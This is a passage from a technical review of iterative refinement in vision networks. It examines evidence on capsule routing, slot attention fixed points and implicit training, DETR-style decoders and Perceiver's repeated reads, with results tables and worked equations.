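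The best capsule result on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, that Mitterreiter and colleagues could find in 2023 was 60.07%, when other networks scored above 90%. According to *Object Learning and Robust 3D Reconstruction* (2025), the computation required for iterative routing has kept capsules on small datasets. In Zhao and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10, going from one iteration to three increased the time per batch from 5.79 to 8.89 milliseconds on a graphics processor. But removing the loop would leave what Li and colleagues identify as a larger bottleneck, the earlier step in which every lower capsule makes a separate prediction for every higher one.

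### Crowding and uncrowding

Almost all these experiments measure classification. *Capsule networks as recurrent models of grouping and segmentation* (Doerig, Schmittwilken and colleagues, 2020) instead tests whether routing can keep a small object separate from the shapes around it.

They used a vernier, which is a pair of vertical lines, one above the other, with a small sideways offset. People can easily tell whether the offset is to the left or right when they see the vernier alone at the edge of their vision. Putting a square around it makes the task much harder, an effect called crowding. Adding more squares on either side makes the task easier again, which is called uncrowding. If stars replace some of the squares, the task becomes hard again. One explanation is that a row of identical squares forms a group that the visual system can separate from the vernier.

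Doerig and colleagues trained ten small capsule networks on images that contained either a vernier or a group of one, three or five identical shapes. The networks had to identify the type of shape, the number of shapes and the direction of the vernier's offset. Verniers and other shapes appeared together only in the test images.

In the test, the networks mostly behaved like people. One surrounding shape reduced their accuracy on the vernier offset, five identical shapes restored it, and rows of alternating shapes usually did not. To see why, the researchers decoded the most active capsules back into images. With a single surrounding shape, information about the shape and the vernier ended up in the same capsule, which damaged both reconstructions. With five identical shapes, the row had its own capsule and the vernier was reconstructed clearly. In a few cases, a network showed uncrowding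 with a mixed row where people don't. The reconstructions suggest that it mistook, for example, diamonds for stars and so treated the row as uniform.

The researchers then replaced the capsule layers with three alternatives that had the same number of neurons:

- a fully connected feedforward layer;
- the same layer with lateral connections, so that its neurons also influenced one another over several steps;
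- the same layer with top-down connections back to the layer below.

The two recurrent versions ran for as many steps as the capsule network had routing iterations. All three learned the training task about as well as the capsule network, but none showed uncrowding, so recurrence alone was not enough to produce it.

The routing loop may not have made the difference. The capsule network has a dedicated group of neurons for the vernier, and the researchers read the offset from that group alone. The other networks have no such group, so the researchers had to use the whole last layer, where information about the surrounding shapes could interfere. A capsule network with permanently equal couplings would have kept the dedicated groups while removing the routing, but the researchers did not include one as a control.

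### Routing iterations and viewing time

The second experiment varied the amount of processing by showing five people a vernier for between 20 and 640 milliseconds, placed between either two lines or two drawings of cuboids. The inner edges of the cuboids were the same two lines, so the vernier's immediate surroundings were the same in both conditions. At short durations, both kinds of neighbour caused crowding. Above about 100 milliseconds, performance improved markedly with the cuboids but much less with the lines. The difference between the two trends was statistically significant (p = 0.003).

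Doerig and colleagues trained 50 capsule networks on similar shapes with eight routing iterations, then tested each with one to eight. They left out seven networks whose accuracy was near perfect or near chance with both kinds of neighbour, which they report didn't change the overall pattern. In the remaining 43, more iterations clearly reduced errors with the cuboids but had only a small effect with the lines (p = 0.002 for the difference). They argue that the network needs several iterations to combine distant edges into a cuboid and separate it from the vernier, whereas the plain lines group too strongly with the vernier to be separated at all.

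Running a network with one iteration after training it with eight might simply disrupt it, which would make later iterations look useful. The lines are a partial check on this, because a general disruption should have affected both conditions. Paik and colleagues also trained networks with routing and tested them without it, but classification accuracy hardly changed.

The match with human vision is looser. The two trends run in the same direction, but there is no set number of milliseconds per iteration. A longer display gives the visual system more input as well as more time, and the brain can keep processing a brief image after it disappears. The human data fit the idea that separating the cuboids takes time, but they don't measure recurrent processing directly.

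Doerig and colleagues acknowledge another limit. During training, the networks saw only groups of identical shapes, so they learned in advance that five squares belong together and that squares and stars do not. The experiment therefore tests whether a network can use known groups to separate a new combination of objects, but not whether routing can discover the groups. The control networks had the same training and still failed, so knowing the groups was not sufficient. Doerig also co-wrote the unfolding argument about recurrence and consciousness, and he and his colleagues accept that a feedforward network could in principle compute the same function as a recurrent one, but they expect it to generalise differently.

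### Does the task explain the disagreement?

To classify an image, the network only has to make the right capsule the most active, and the equal-weight sum usually does this. To report the vernier's offset, it needs accurate details from one capsule despite interference from the neighbouring shapes. Further iterations could remove some of that interference without changing which capsule is most active. Routing might therefore help with crowding even though Paik and colleagues found that it rarely changes the predicted class.

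Overlapping digits are a problem for this explanation, because they also interfere with each other and Gu and Tresp's network separated them without routing. However, that network trained on overlapping digits, so its matrices could learn to deal with the interference. Doerig and colleagues' networks first saw a vernier combined with surrounding shapes in the test. Unfamiliar images alone don't make routing useful, since routing didn't help with rotated or shifted digits, but each of those images contained only one object. Routing may help mainly when a network has to separate familiar objects in an unfamiliar combination.

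Only the crowding study supports that narrower claim, and all its capsule networks used routing during training. The most useful next experiment would train Gu and Tresp's version, with equal couplings from the start, on the same verniers and shapes. If it also showed uncrowding, the cause would be the separate capsules and not the loop.

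## Do repeated slot attention steps help, and do the slots settle?

Researchers can test whether repeated steps improve a trained slot attention network by running it for more or fewer steps. To test whether repetition helps a network learn to group at all, they can train separate networks with different numbers of steps. The answers can differ, as in EfficientMORL, where refinement was vital early in training but made almost no difference to the finished network's segmentation.

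### Running a trained network for longer

Locatello and colleagues trained their network on CLEVR6 with three steps, and segmentation improved when they tested it with more. CLEVR6 left little room for improvement because three steps already gave an ARI of 98.8. The improvement was larger on the full CLEVR dataset, which has up to ten objects per scene and for which the network had eleven slots instead of seven. Random starts can go wrong in more ways in a crowded scene, for example when two slots start close to the same cube, and further steps may correct this. For some random starts, the grouping was still improving after five steps.

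On the supervised task of listing each object's properties, a network trained with three steps also generally did better when run for up to seven. But in some difficult scenes, the predicted positions became less accurate while the other properties improved. Training computed the error only after the third step, so the network was not directly trained to keep every property accurate in later steps.

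### Training with more steps

Networks that Locatello and colleagues trained with a single step did clearly worse on both tasks than networks trained with three. This partly settles whether the extra steps are needed, which the attention maps left open.

Training with more than three steps also lowered the scores, because the networks learned more slowly but had the same number of training updates. The researchers suggest computing the error after every step, as IODINE does, to reduce this problem. The lower scores might mean that steps beyond the third add little to the grouping, or that they help but make the network harder to train. The improvement from extra steps at test time favours the second explanation, as does a later method that changes only how the loop is trained.

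### Treating the loop as a search for a fixed point

Write $s$ for all the slots together, $x$ for the feature map and $w$ for the learned parameters. One refinement step is then $s_{t+1} = f_w(s_t, x)$, and a fixed point is a set of slots $s^*$ with

$$s^* = f_w(s^*, x) .$$

In the earlier example with two red and two blue regions, a single number describes both slots: slot A's share $p$ of each red region. With a sharpness of 4, one step is

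$$p \leftarrow \sigma\big(4(2p - 1)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}} .$$

From the example's start at 0.6, the share approaches a fixed point near 0.979.

Chang, Griffiths and Levine (2022), in *Object Representations as Fixed Points*, use this view to change how slot attention learns. Ordinary training unrolls the loop and sends the error signal back through every step. At each step the signal is multiplied by the Jacobian $J$, a table of derivatives showing how a small change in each slot entry before the step affects each entry after it. In the example, $J$ is a single number, the slope of the update, which is 2 at the tie $p = 0.5$. Seven steps close to the tie would therefore multiply the signal by about $2^7 = 128$. Chang and colleagues found that slot attention's Jacobian grows during ordinary training, which makes training unstable.

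If the loop reaches a fixed point, training can ignore the path that led there. Changing the parameters affects $s^*$ in two ways: it alters the update directly, and it moves the slots to which the update applies. Differentiating both sides of the fixed-point equation gives

$$\frac{ds^*}{dw} = J \, \frac{ds^*}{dw} + \frac{\partial f_w}{\partial w} .$$

Solving for $ds^*/dw$ and multiplying by the derivative of the loss $\ell$ gives the formula from the implicit function theorem:

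$$\frac{d\ell}{dw} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s^*} \, (I - J)^{-1} \, \frac{\partial f_w(s^*, x)}{\partial w} .$$

Everything on the right depends only on the fixed point, so the computer doesn't have to store the earlier steps. But inverting $I - J$ is expensive when the slots have many entries. The Neumann series replaces the inverse with a sum,

$$(I - J)^{-1} = I + J + J^2 + J^3 + \dots ,$$

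which is the matrix version of $1/(1 - r) = 1 + r + r^2 + \dots$ and holds if the powers of $J$ shrink towards zero. The first-order Neumann approximation that Chang and colleagues use keeps only the first term, $I$:

$$\frac{d\ell}{dw} \approx \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s^*} \, \frac{\partial f_w(s^*, x)}{\partial w} .$$

The network runs its loop as usual, treats the resulting slots as constants, runs one more step, and backpropagates the error through that step only. This takes one extra line of code. The update still changes the earlier steps, because they share their weights with the last one. The memory needed for backpropagation doesn't grow with the number of steps.

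Suppose the sharpness in the example is a learned parameter. At the fixed point near 0.979, the slope is about 0.166, and the exact formula gives a change in $p$ of 0.0239 per unit change in sharpness. The approximation gives 0.0199, which has the right sign but is 17% too small. The error would be much larger close to a tie, where the slope exceeds 1 and the series doesn't converge.

### Training through the last step only

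Chang and colleagues tested their method, implicit slot attention, mainly on SLATE, a network that combines slot attention with a transformer decoder. The relative residual, which is how much one more step would change the slots relative to their size, was close to zero. They conclude that the loop approximately reaches a fixed point, but add that no theory guarantees it.

The new training method lowered the mean squared error of the reconstructed images on all three datasets.

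| Dataset | Ordinary training | Implicit training |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVR with mirrors | 67.04 | 10.66 |
| ShapeStacks (simulated stacks of blocks) | 312.14 | 108.67 |
| COCO (everyday photographs) | 1821.75 | 1659.15 |

On ShapeStacks, both final runs with ordinary training put the whole foreground in one slot, while implicit training separated the objects. On COCO, the attention maps didn't consistently match objects under either method, so the lower error there is not evidence of better grouping. Implicit training was also less sensitive to the number of steps, and it remained stable without gradient clipping, which limits the size of each training update, while ordinary training did not.

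One experiment replaced the repeated slot attention update with Broyden's method, a general technique for solving equations, to find the fixed point. Combined with implicit training, this produced the same learning curve as the usual loop. This suggests that the model needs to reach the fixed point but doesn't need slot attention's own sequence of steps to get there. However, Broyden's method is also iterative and had up to seven iterations here, so the experiment doesn't show that a single pass would be enough.

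Implicit training sends the error through only one step, so Chang and colleagues tested on CLEVR whether one step is enough. A network with one ordinary step trained stably, but its reconstruction error was about twice that of a network with seven implicitly trained steps. Both networks backpropagate through a single step and differ mainly in how many steps come before it, which makes this a good test of repetition. If this comparison and the one in the table used similar settings, one ordinary step would have an error of roughly 21, far below the 67.04 for ordinary training of the full loop. Most of the larger improvement in the table would then come from avoiding a harmful training signal, and a smaller part from the extra steps.

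Reconstruction error is also only an indirect measure of grouping. *Improving Object-Centric Learning with Query Optimization* (Jia, Liu and Huang, 2022) compared the two training methods with the same encoder and decoder. On Stanford Dogs, a set of photographs in which the network must separate a dog from the background, overlap with the true outline rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. On ShapeStacks, foreground ARI rose from 86.7 to 88.3, but a score that is stricter about outlines fell from 84.8 to 76.8.

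### Learning where to start

Jia and colleagues wanted each slot to start from its own learned vector instead of a random one, but Locatello and colleagues had found that separate learned starting distributions made it harder to find objects without labels. Implicit training also stops the error signal from reaching the starting vectors, so they never improve.

Their method, BO-QSA (bi-level optimized query slot attention), avoids this problem with a straight-through gradient. Before the last step of the loop, the network adds the starting vectors to the slots and subtracts a copy of them that is treated as a constant. This leaves the slot values unchanged but lets the gradient reach the starting vectors. The gradient is biased because it ignores the steps before the last one, but it still improves the starting vectors. Small random disturbances early in most of the training runs also help.

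A test on Stanford Dogs shows how the choice of starting vectors trades off against the number of steps. One version in the test used fixed, untrained starting vectors.

| Starting vectors | Steps in training | Overlap with the true outline |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, no training signal | 3 | 59.3% |
| Fixed, no training signal | 7 | 80.5% |
| Learned (BO-QSA) | 3 | 82.5% |

Using more than seven steps brought no further improvement. Four extra steps nearly made up for a poor start, and learning the start made them unnecessary. Random starts with implicit training reached 80.8% in the main comparison, so a fixed, untrained start seems to be especially harmful. When the researchers varied the number of steps at test time, BO-QSA was already well ahead of the other versions after one step. However, this network had only two slots, one for the dog and one for the background, and separating those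 is simpler than separating several similar objects.

Giving each slot its own learned starting vector also has a drawback, because the slots are no longer fully interchangeable. In BO-QSA, they come to specialise in particular colours, contours or positions. An engineer can't simply add more slots after training. In this respect, they are more like capsules than the original slots are.

The benefit is less clear on varied photographs. Liu and colleagues, who developed MetaSlot, compared the methods on COCO with the same pretrained encoder. BO-QSA had a slightly higher mBO than plain slot attention (28.3 compared with 27.7) but a lower foreground ARI (35.0 compared with 38.6). MetaSlot, which runs the loop a second time after removing duplicate slots, had an mBO of 29.5 and a foreground ARI of 40.3. Without the mask that removes duplicates, its scores fell to 28.5 and 38.2, close to those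 of plain slot attention. A second run of the loop seems to help mainly when it starts from a better set of slots.

### Starting from the image

Even when the starting vectors, or queries, are learned, they are the same for every image. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothing Slot Attention Iterations and Recurrences*, add a small transformer block that adapts them to the image before the loop begins. They call this preheating. During training, the block learns to predict the slots that the loop will produce at the end. The error from the main task does not pass back into the block.

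On COCO, preheating raised the sum of ARI and foreground ARI from 56.9 ± 2.5 to 68.3 ± 0.8 over three training runs. Using another slot attention module as the preheater gave 63.3 ± 1.4. Preheating adds a pass over the feature map, with its own parameters, so part of the gain may come from more computation.

The loop still helped after preheating. The total of four segmentation scores rose over the three steps with and without preheating, but the preheated network produced a good segmentation at the first step and ended with a better one. Zhao and colleagues added the scores together because the individual scores did not follow a clear pattern from step to step, so the rising total doesn't mean that every aspect of the grouping improved at every step.

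*Rethinking Temporal Consistency in Video Object-Centric Learning* uses a simpler method with no additional learned module. It scores each region of the image by how similar its features are to those of neighbouring regions, minus a penalty for similarity to the average of the whole image. The slots start from high-scoring regions, which often lie near the middle of an object.

On YouTube-VIS, a dataset of real videos, this start with one step per frame beat a start that didn't depend on the image, with three steps on the first frame and two on each later frame. ARI was 34.6 ± 0.7 versus 32.1 ± 0.8, and mBO was 31.2 ± 0.5 versus 29.9 ± 0.3. The paper concludes that much of the iteration makes up for poor starting slots.

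That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment changed the start and the number of steps together. A full test would also run the image-based start for three steps and the other start for one. Some of the grouping also happens before slot attention begins, because the pretrained encoder gives regions of one object similar features and the starting procedure compares those features. On this evidence, a loop matters less when other parts of the network have already found roughly where the objects are.

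### Steps within a frame and across frames

In video, one frame's slots are a good starting point for the next frame's. A slot that described a ball in one frame probably needs only a small correction in the next, so Zhao and colleagues use three steps on the first frame and one on each later frame. They compared this with using one or three steps on every frame, again using the sum of ARI and foreground ARI as the score.

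| Steps on first frame, later frames | YouTube-VIS | MOVi-C |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 105.6 ± 2.2 | 136.3 ± 7.1 |
| 1, 1 | 97.4 ± 11.4 | 133.9 ± 15.0 |
| 3, 3 | 103.4 ± 6.8 | 132.7 ± 8.4 |

The mixed schedule has the highest average on both datasets, but the results don't establish that it is the best, because the spreads overlap and each average covers only three training runs. The results suggest that repeating the update three times on every frame adds little once the slots carry over from the previous frame. Results varied most between runs when every frame used one step, perhaps because a bad grouping on the first frame can persist. On MOVi-C, the slots started from boxes drawn around the objects in the first frame, which may explain why a single step did relatively well there.

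Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the first frame and later frames should share weights. They report scores of 68.3 with sharing and 52.3 without it, both reportedly on YouTube-VIS. However, the same default network scores 105.6 on YouTube-VIS in the table above, and 68.3 is its score on COCO. The comparison probably contains a reporting error, so it is weak evidence for sharing weights.

Carrying slots across frames has a different effect from repeating steps within one frame. *Rethinking Temporal Consistency in Video Object-Centric Learning* compared a standard video model with a version that segmented every frame independently. Their ARIs were nearly equal when scored frame by frame (41.9 and 41.7), but over whole clips the standard model reached 32.1 and the independent version only 12.1, because the independent version's slots kept switching objects. Connecting the frames thus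 kept each object in the same slot but hardly improved the grouping within a frame.

Simple methods can keep objects in the same slots across frames. The standard model uses a learned module to predict the starting slots for the next frame. Copying the old slots unchanged gave an ARI of 33.0 ± 1.1, compared with 32.1 ± 0.8 for the learned module. The paper's own method finds new slots in each frame, without carrying any forward, and then pairs them with the most similar slots from the previous frame.

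### Is there only one fixed point?

Zhao and colleagues justify preheating with a mathematical argument. They say that a slot attention step is usually a contraction, which means that it brings any two sets of slots closer together by at least a fixed factor:

$$\| f(s) - f(s') \| \le \alpha \, \| s - s' \| , \qquad \alpha < 1 .$$

Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees exactly one fixed point, and repeating the step leads to it from any start. A start closer to this point would also end up closer after three steps. They cite Jia and colleagues for the contraction, but Jia and colleagues' account of the loop as a search for a fixed point doesn't require the update to be a contraction.

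The claim that the network is a contraction can't hold for all possible slots if the network separates objects, because a contraction has at most one fixed point. Suppose a fixed point has the cube in slot 1 and the ball in slot 2. Slot attention treats the slots alike, so swapping their contents gives another fixed point. A fixed point can be unique only if every reordering leaves it unchanged, which requires all the slots to be identical. A network that was a contraction everywhere would therefore be useless for grouping, because its slots would all approach the same description.

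Both cases occur in the red and blue example. With a sharpness of 1, the update for $p$ has a slope of at most 0.5, so it is a contraction. Its single fixed point is $p = 0.5$, where both slots hold the average of the whole image. With a sharpness of 4, the update has three fixed points.

| Fixed point | Slope | What happens nearby |
|---|---|---|
| $p \approx 0.021$ | 0.166 | shares move towards it |
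| $p = 0.5$ | 2 | shares move away from it |
| $p \approx 0.979$ | 0.166 | shares move towards it |

The first and last are the same grouping with the slots swapped. The middle one is unstable, since a start at 0.501 eventually leads to 0.979 and a start at 0.499 leads to 0.021. The update is therefore not a contraction over the whole range. Its slope at a share $p$ is $8q(1 - q)$, where $q$ is the share after the step. The slope equals 1 at $p \approx 0.72$, where $q \approx 0.854$. For shares above 0.72, the slope is less than 1 and the update brings different shares closer together. A start at 0.6 moves to 0.690 and then to 0.821, so the loop has to amplify the difference between the slots for two steps before it can settle.

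A local contraction of this sort is a reasonable hypothesis for real networks too. Researchers have proved one for a related form of attention in modern Hopfield networks, which store patterns and retrieve the one most similar to a given input. According to *Basin-Preserving Discretizations of Modern Hopfield Retrieval Dynamics* (2026), each well-separated pattern has a surrounding region in which the update is a contraction with exactly one fixed point, and a single step from anywhere in that region lands close to the pattern. The proof doesn't apply to slot attention, where slots compete and the update is learned. Repeated attention also doesn't always settle. *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) points to experiments in which repeated self-attention, where a set of vectors attend to one another, oscillated.

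Zhao and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their argument was an illustration "rather than a rigorous global guarantee" and that the loop seeks a local fixed point. They measured how far the slots moved at each step on COCO, as a fraction of their previous size. After 60,000 training updates, the preheated network's slots moved by 0.74, 0.31 and 0.16 in the three steps. Without preheating, the figures were 0.79, 0.40 and 0.18.

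We would expect shrinking movements near a stable fixed point, though three of them along one path can't prove that the update is a contraction. They also show that the slots have not fully settled when the loop normally stops. If each later movement were half the previous one, the slots would still have about 0.16 to go after the third step. That fits the improvement Locatello and colleagues found with extra steps, and is compatible with the near-zero residuals Chang and colleagues measured in networks that mostly ran for seven steps.

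## Do DETR and Perceiver refine their queries by the same kind of loop?

Slot attention repeats one learned step until its slots nearly stop changing. DETR, which detects objects in photographs, and Perceiver, a general-purpose network for images, sound and other data, also revise a fixed number of vectors several times. But DETR has separate parameters for each revision, so its decoder is a stack of layers rather than a loop. Perceiver can reuse the same parameters, which makes it a loop, but that loop doesn't group an image into objects.

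### How DETR detects objects

An object detector outputs a box and a class label for each object in a photograph. Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, trained DETR to do this on COCO's labelled photographs. A convolutional network first computes a feature map. Six encoder layers then refine the map with self-attention, in which each region gathers information from every other region. The encoded image stays fixed after the last encoder layer.

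DETR's decoder starts from 100 object queries, learned vectors that are the same for every image, and passes them through six layers, each with three steps.

1. Self-attention lets each query gather information from the other queries.
2. Cross-attention adds a weighted average of features from the encoded image to each query.
3. A small feedforward network processes each query separately.

A prediction network turns every query into a box and a label. COCO images contain seven objects on average, so most queries should get the label "no object".

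During training, the network needs a rule for which query should have found which object. DETR pads the list of true objects $y_i$ with "no object" entries until it is as long as the list of predictions $\hat{y}$, then looks for the pairing $\sigma$ with the lowest total cost:

$$\hat{\sigma} = \arg\min_{\sigma} \sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{match}}(y_i, \hat{y}_{\sigma(i)}) .$$

The cost of matching a prediction to a real object is low if the prediction gives the correct class a high probability and its box fits well. Suppose two queries both predict good boxes around the only dog in a picture, one at a cost of −0.8 and the other at −0.6. The matching pairs the dog with the first query, and the loss pushes the second towards "no object", even though its box is also good.

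Like slots, the queries have to start out different, but DETR learns a separate vector for each query instead of drawing the vectors at random. The queries come to specialise in particular image areas and box sizes, but apparently not in particular classes. Carion and colleagues made an artificial image with 24 giraffes, and DETR found all of them, although no training image had more than 13.

### What each decoder layer adds

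DETR applies the matching and the loss after every decoder layer, using the same prediction network each time. Each decoder layer therefore learns to produce usable boxes, and researchers can compare the detections from one layer to the next. IODINE also trains on the output of every step.

The usual measure is average precision (AP), a score out of 100 that rewards finding objects with the right label and a tight box, and penalises false or duplicate detections. DETR's AP rose at every layer, by 8.2 points between the first and the last, where it reached 42.0.

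Part of this improvement comes from removing duplicates. Older detectors remove them with non-maximum suppression (NMS), a hand-written rule that deletes any box overlapping strongly with a higher-scoring one. When Carion and colleagues added NMS after each layer, AP rose at the first layer, rose less at later ones and fell slightly at the end, where NMS deleted correct boxes. They explain that a single layer can't compare the queries' results with one another. Self-attention comes first in each layer, so in the first layer it runs before the queries contain anything from the image. From the second layer on, self-attention can detect that two queries describe the same object and suppress one.

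The rise of 8.2 points doesn't settle how much depth is needed, because the first layer of a six-layer decoder might do worse than a one-layer decoder. *Efficient DETR* (2021) compared decoders of different depths and still found a gap of 10.3 AP between six layers and one. It attributes this gap partly to training, because a deeper decoder receives the loss more times. It also suggests that DETR needs six layers because its queries start out unrelated to the image, which fits the finding that slot attention needs fewer steps when its slots start near the objects.

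The encoder also helps separate objects. Its last layer's attention maps already show individual objects separately, and removing all six encoder layers lowered AP from 40.6 to 36.7 in a shorter training run. The decoder mostly attends to the extremities of objects, such as heads and legs. That is enough to place a box, whereas a slot's attention in slot attention tends to cover the whole object.

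### Refining boxes from layer to layer

DETR predicts each box from scratch after every layer. *Deformable DETR* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2020) instead lets each layer correct the previous layer's box. Its cross-attention also samples a few points around a reference point for each query, whereas DETR's covers the whole feature map. This made training much faster. Deformable DETR reached 43.8 AP after 50 passes through the training data, while a high-resolution version of DETR needed 500 passes to reach 43.3.

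Four numbers between 0 and 1 describe a box: the position of its centre, its width and its height. Layer $d$ predicts a correction $\Delta b^d$ to each number and computes

$$b^d = \sigma\big(\Delta b^d + \sigma^{-1}(b^{d-1})\big) ,$$

where $\sigma$ is now the logistic function. If the centre is at 0.60 and the correction is 0.2, the centre moves to 0.65. The next layer samples its points around the new box and spreads them in proportion to the box's size, so each correction changes where the network gathers features next.

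Box refinement raised AP from 43.8 to 45.4. Most of the gain was on large objects (58.0 to 61.7), while AP on small objects barely changed (26.4 to 26.8). Taking the initial boxes from the encoded image, rather than using the same ones for every image, added another 0.8 points.

During training, Zhu and colleagues block the error signal at the previous box, so each layer learns to correct the box it receives. Implicit slot attention also blocks the signal between steps, but Zhu and colleagues block it only through the boxes, and it still passes between layers through the query vectors. Their design is also slightly less like a loop than DETR's, because each layer has its own prediction network.

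### Separate layers or one repeated layer

Write $q_t$ for the queries after layer $t$, $s_t$ for the slots after step $t$, and $x$ for the encoded image. The two updates are

$$q_t = f_{w_t}(q_{t-1}, x) \quad \text{(DETR)}, \qquad s_t = f_w(s_{t-1}, x) \quad \text{(slot attention)} .$$

The difference is the subscript on the weights. Each of DETR's layers learns its own, so the network has no seventh layer to run and no single update that could have a fixed point. (Whether shared weights matter to recurrent processing theory is a separate question.)

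DETR-style layers aren't automatically interchangeable, either. *Enhanced Training of Query-Based Object Detection via Selective Query Recollection* (2022) took a six-layer decoder, trained so that its last layer received queries from all the earlier ones, and used that last layer six times in a row, which gave 0 AP. The layer's outputs differed too much from its usual inputs for it to improve them further. A single shared layer that was also trained to refine its own output reached 42.8 AP in five passes, compared with 42.5 for the earlier design with separate layers, and the model took up 70% less memory.

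In that study, simply training a shared layer from the start had failed on AdaMixer, a DETR-style detector. Wang, Teng and Wang (2023) got AdaMixer to work with shared weights in *Deep Equilibrium Object Detection*. They kept a separate first layer and repeated a second one. The separate layer doesn't obviously explain their success, since removing it from a later version lowered the score by only 0.1 points.

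AdaMixer with six separate layers had 134 million parameters and scored 42.7 AP. The versions with a shared layer had 61 million parameters. The table gives their AP under ordinary training, where each number of passes had its own network, and under fixed-point training, where one network was run for different numbers of passes.

| Passes | Ordinary training | Fixed-point training |
|---|---|---|
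| 6 | 43.4 | 44.3 |
| 8 | 44.2 | 44.9 |
| 12 | 44.2 | – |
| 16 | 43.8 | 45.2 |
| 20 | 43.7 | – |
| 25 | – | 45.3 |

Sharing the weights therefore improved accuracy here while more than halving the number of parameters. With ordinary training, the network got worse beyond 12 passes, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to unstable gradients. The fixed-point version kept improving with more passes, but going from 8 to 25 added only 0.4 points and cut the speed from 12 to about five images per second.

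Fixed-point training resembles implicit slot attention, but it keeps the first two terms of the Neumann series, $I + J$, whereas Chang and colleagues kept only the first, $I$. In Wang and colleagues' detector, keeping one term gave 41.9 AP and keeping two gave 45.5. Wang and colleagues also add noise to the queries and boxes during training. Without the noise, AP was 44.3, almost the same as the best result of ordinary training, so the noise may account for much of the difference between the two columns.

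A detector can also repeat its whole decoder. *DiffusionDet* (2022) trains a detector to recover correct boxes from noisy ones, and can then run all six decoder stages several times on the same image. Earlier detectors gained little or nothing from this, presumably because their training never included it. *ReDiffDet* (2026), which detects ships, vehicles and harbours in aerial images, became more accurate as the number of steps rose from one to eight. But it pools the boxes from several steps before removing duplicates, so some of the gain may come from having more boxes to choose from.

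### Perceiver reads the image repeatedly

A small 224 × 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, so self-attention between all of them would require about 2.5 billion comparisons per layer. *Perceiver* (Jaegle, Gimeno and colleagues, 2021) avoids this with 512 learned vectors called latents. The latents gather information from the pixels by cross-attention, which takes about 26 million comparisons, and then exchange information among themselves in six layers of self-attention. The best-performing Perceiver on ImageNet repeats this cycle eight times. Each cross-attention computes its queries from the latents, so earlier processing influences what information the network takes from the pixels next.

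Perceiver's first read has its own weights, because sharing them with the later reads made training unstable. The other seven reads share one set, and the self-attention layers also share weights between cycles. Jaegle and colleagues describe the result as a recurrent network "unrolled in depth using the same input".

Perceiver's latents are not slots, although the paper also compares them to cluster centres. The network averages the latents and outputs one class for the whole photograph, so nothing in training requires a latent to represent an object. In the paper's attention maps, a dog is clearly visible at the first read, but later reads produce tartan-like patterns across the image. Perceiver therefore resembles slot attention more than DETR does in its use of shared weights, but less in its task.

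Its ablations compare different numbers of reads, placed either all at the start or between self-attention blocks. The table shows ImageNet accuracy in per cent.

| Reads | All at the start | Spread through the network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7 | 76.7 |
| 2 | 76.7 | 76.5 |
| 4 | 75.9 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 73.7 | 78.0 |

With eight reads, the two arrangements use the same number of parameters and the same amount of computation, yet they differ by 4.3 points. Reading again is evidently more useful after the network has processed what it read before. But the gain over a single read is only 1.3 points, for 75% more computation, and two or four reads brought no gain. Even the network with one read contains a loop, because it repeats its self-attention blocks with shared weights.

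Weight sharing had a larger effect. It raised accuracy on new images from 72.9% to 78.0% and cut the number of parameters from 326 million to 45 million. Accuracy on the training images fell from 87.7% to 79.5%, so sharing helped by reducing overfitting. The gain is therefore weak evidence about whether repeating a step is a better way to compute the answer.

The follow-up, *Perceiver IO* (Jaegle, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), reads the input once instead of repeatedly, processes the latents, and uses a further set of queries to produce outputs of any size, such as the motion of every pixel in a video. Jaegle and colleagues found that repeated reads brought relatively small improvements and slowed training considerably. With a slightly different training procedure, a Perceiver with one read scored 78.6% on ImageNet, more than the earlier network had reached with eight. Perceiver IO's standard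 ImageNet models still share weights between self-attention blocks, but the version pretrained on 300 million images does not, perhaps because overfitting is less of a problem with so much data.

### Competition between queries

DETR and Perceiver also differ from slot attention in using ordinary cross-attention, with the softmax over the regions, so several queries can concentrate on the same dog. DETR discourages duplicates through one-to-one matching and self-attention between queries. The matching needs the correct answers, so it operates only during training, and the finished network relies on self-attention to discourage duplicates.

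A detector can also work without this indirect competition. *NMS Strikes Back* (2022) replaces the one-to-one matching with a rule that assigns predictions to objects by overlap, and uses NMS to remove duplicates. Both accuracy and training speed improved significantly. Competition matters more for segmentation, where each pixel should belong to one segment. DETR's segmentation version introduces it only at the end, by giving each pixel to the mask with the highest score.

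Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *kMaX-DeepLab*, put competition back into the decoder. Their k-means mask transformer treats object queries as cluster centres and assigns every region $i$ entirely to the query that matches it best. If $R_j$ is the set of regions assigned to query $c_j$, the update is

$$c_j \leftarrow c_j + \sum_{i \in R_j} v_i ,$$

where $v_i$ is the region's value vector. Where slot attention gave slot A a share of 0.769 of a red region in the earlier example, the k-means rule would give A the whole region.

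Yu and colleagues measured the effect with panoptic quality, a score out of 100 for how well a model divides an image into labelled objects and background areas. Replacing the usual softmax over regions with the k-means rule raised the score by 5.2 points. A hard assignment passes no useful gradient back, so they also train the assignments directly on the correct masks after every decoder layer. Some of the gain may come from this extra training, but the result fits the earlier evidence from *Inverted-Attention Transformers can Learn Object Representations* that the choice of softmax axis matters.

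The k-means decoder has six layers. In one image, the first layers put the top of an elephant's head, its trunk and its body in separate clusters, which later layers merged. Most of the regrouping happens in the first three layers, and Yu and colleagues found that three were enough for good results. Slot attention usually takes about that many steps, but it repeats one step on one input, whereas the k-means decoder uses two layers at each of three resolutions, so the feature map becomes finer as the queries improve.

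### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Many current detectors still have DETR's layered decoder. *LoopDVR* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares recent compact models, including DEIMv2, RT-DETRv4, RF-DETR and EdgeCrafter. In the typical design it describes, a vision transformer computes the features, an encoder combines them at several scales, and a decoder refines queries and boxes with deformable attention. This decoder reads the encoded image without changing it, whereas the decoder of the segmentation model Segment Anything also updates the encoded image. EdgeCrafter's largest detector scores 57.9 AP with 49 million parameters, compared with 42.0 AP and 41 million for the original DETR. YOLO26, from a rival family of detectors, reaches 55.0 AP with 25 million. RF-DETR and EdgeCrafter also have versions that predict segmentation masks.

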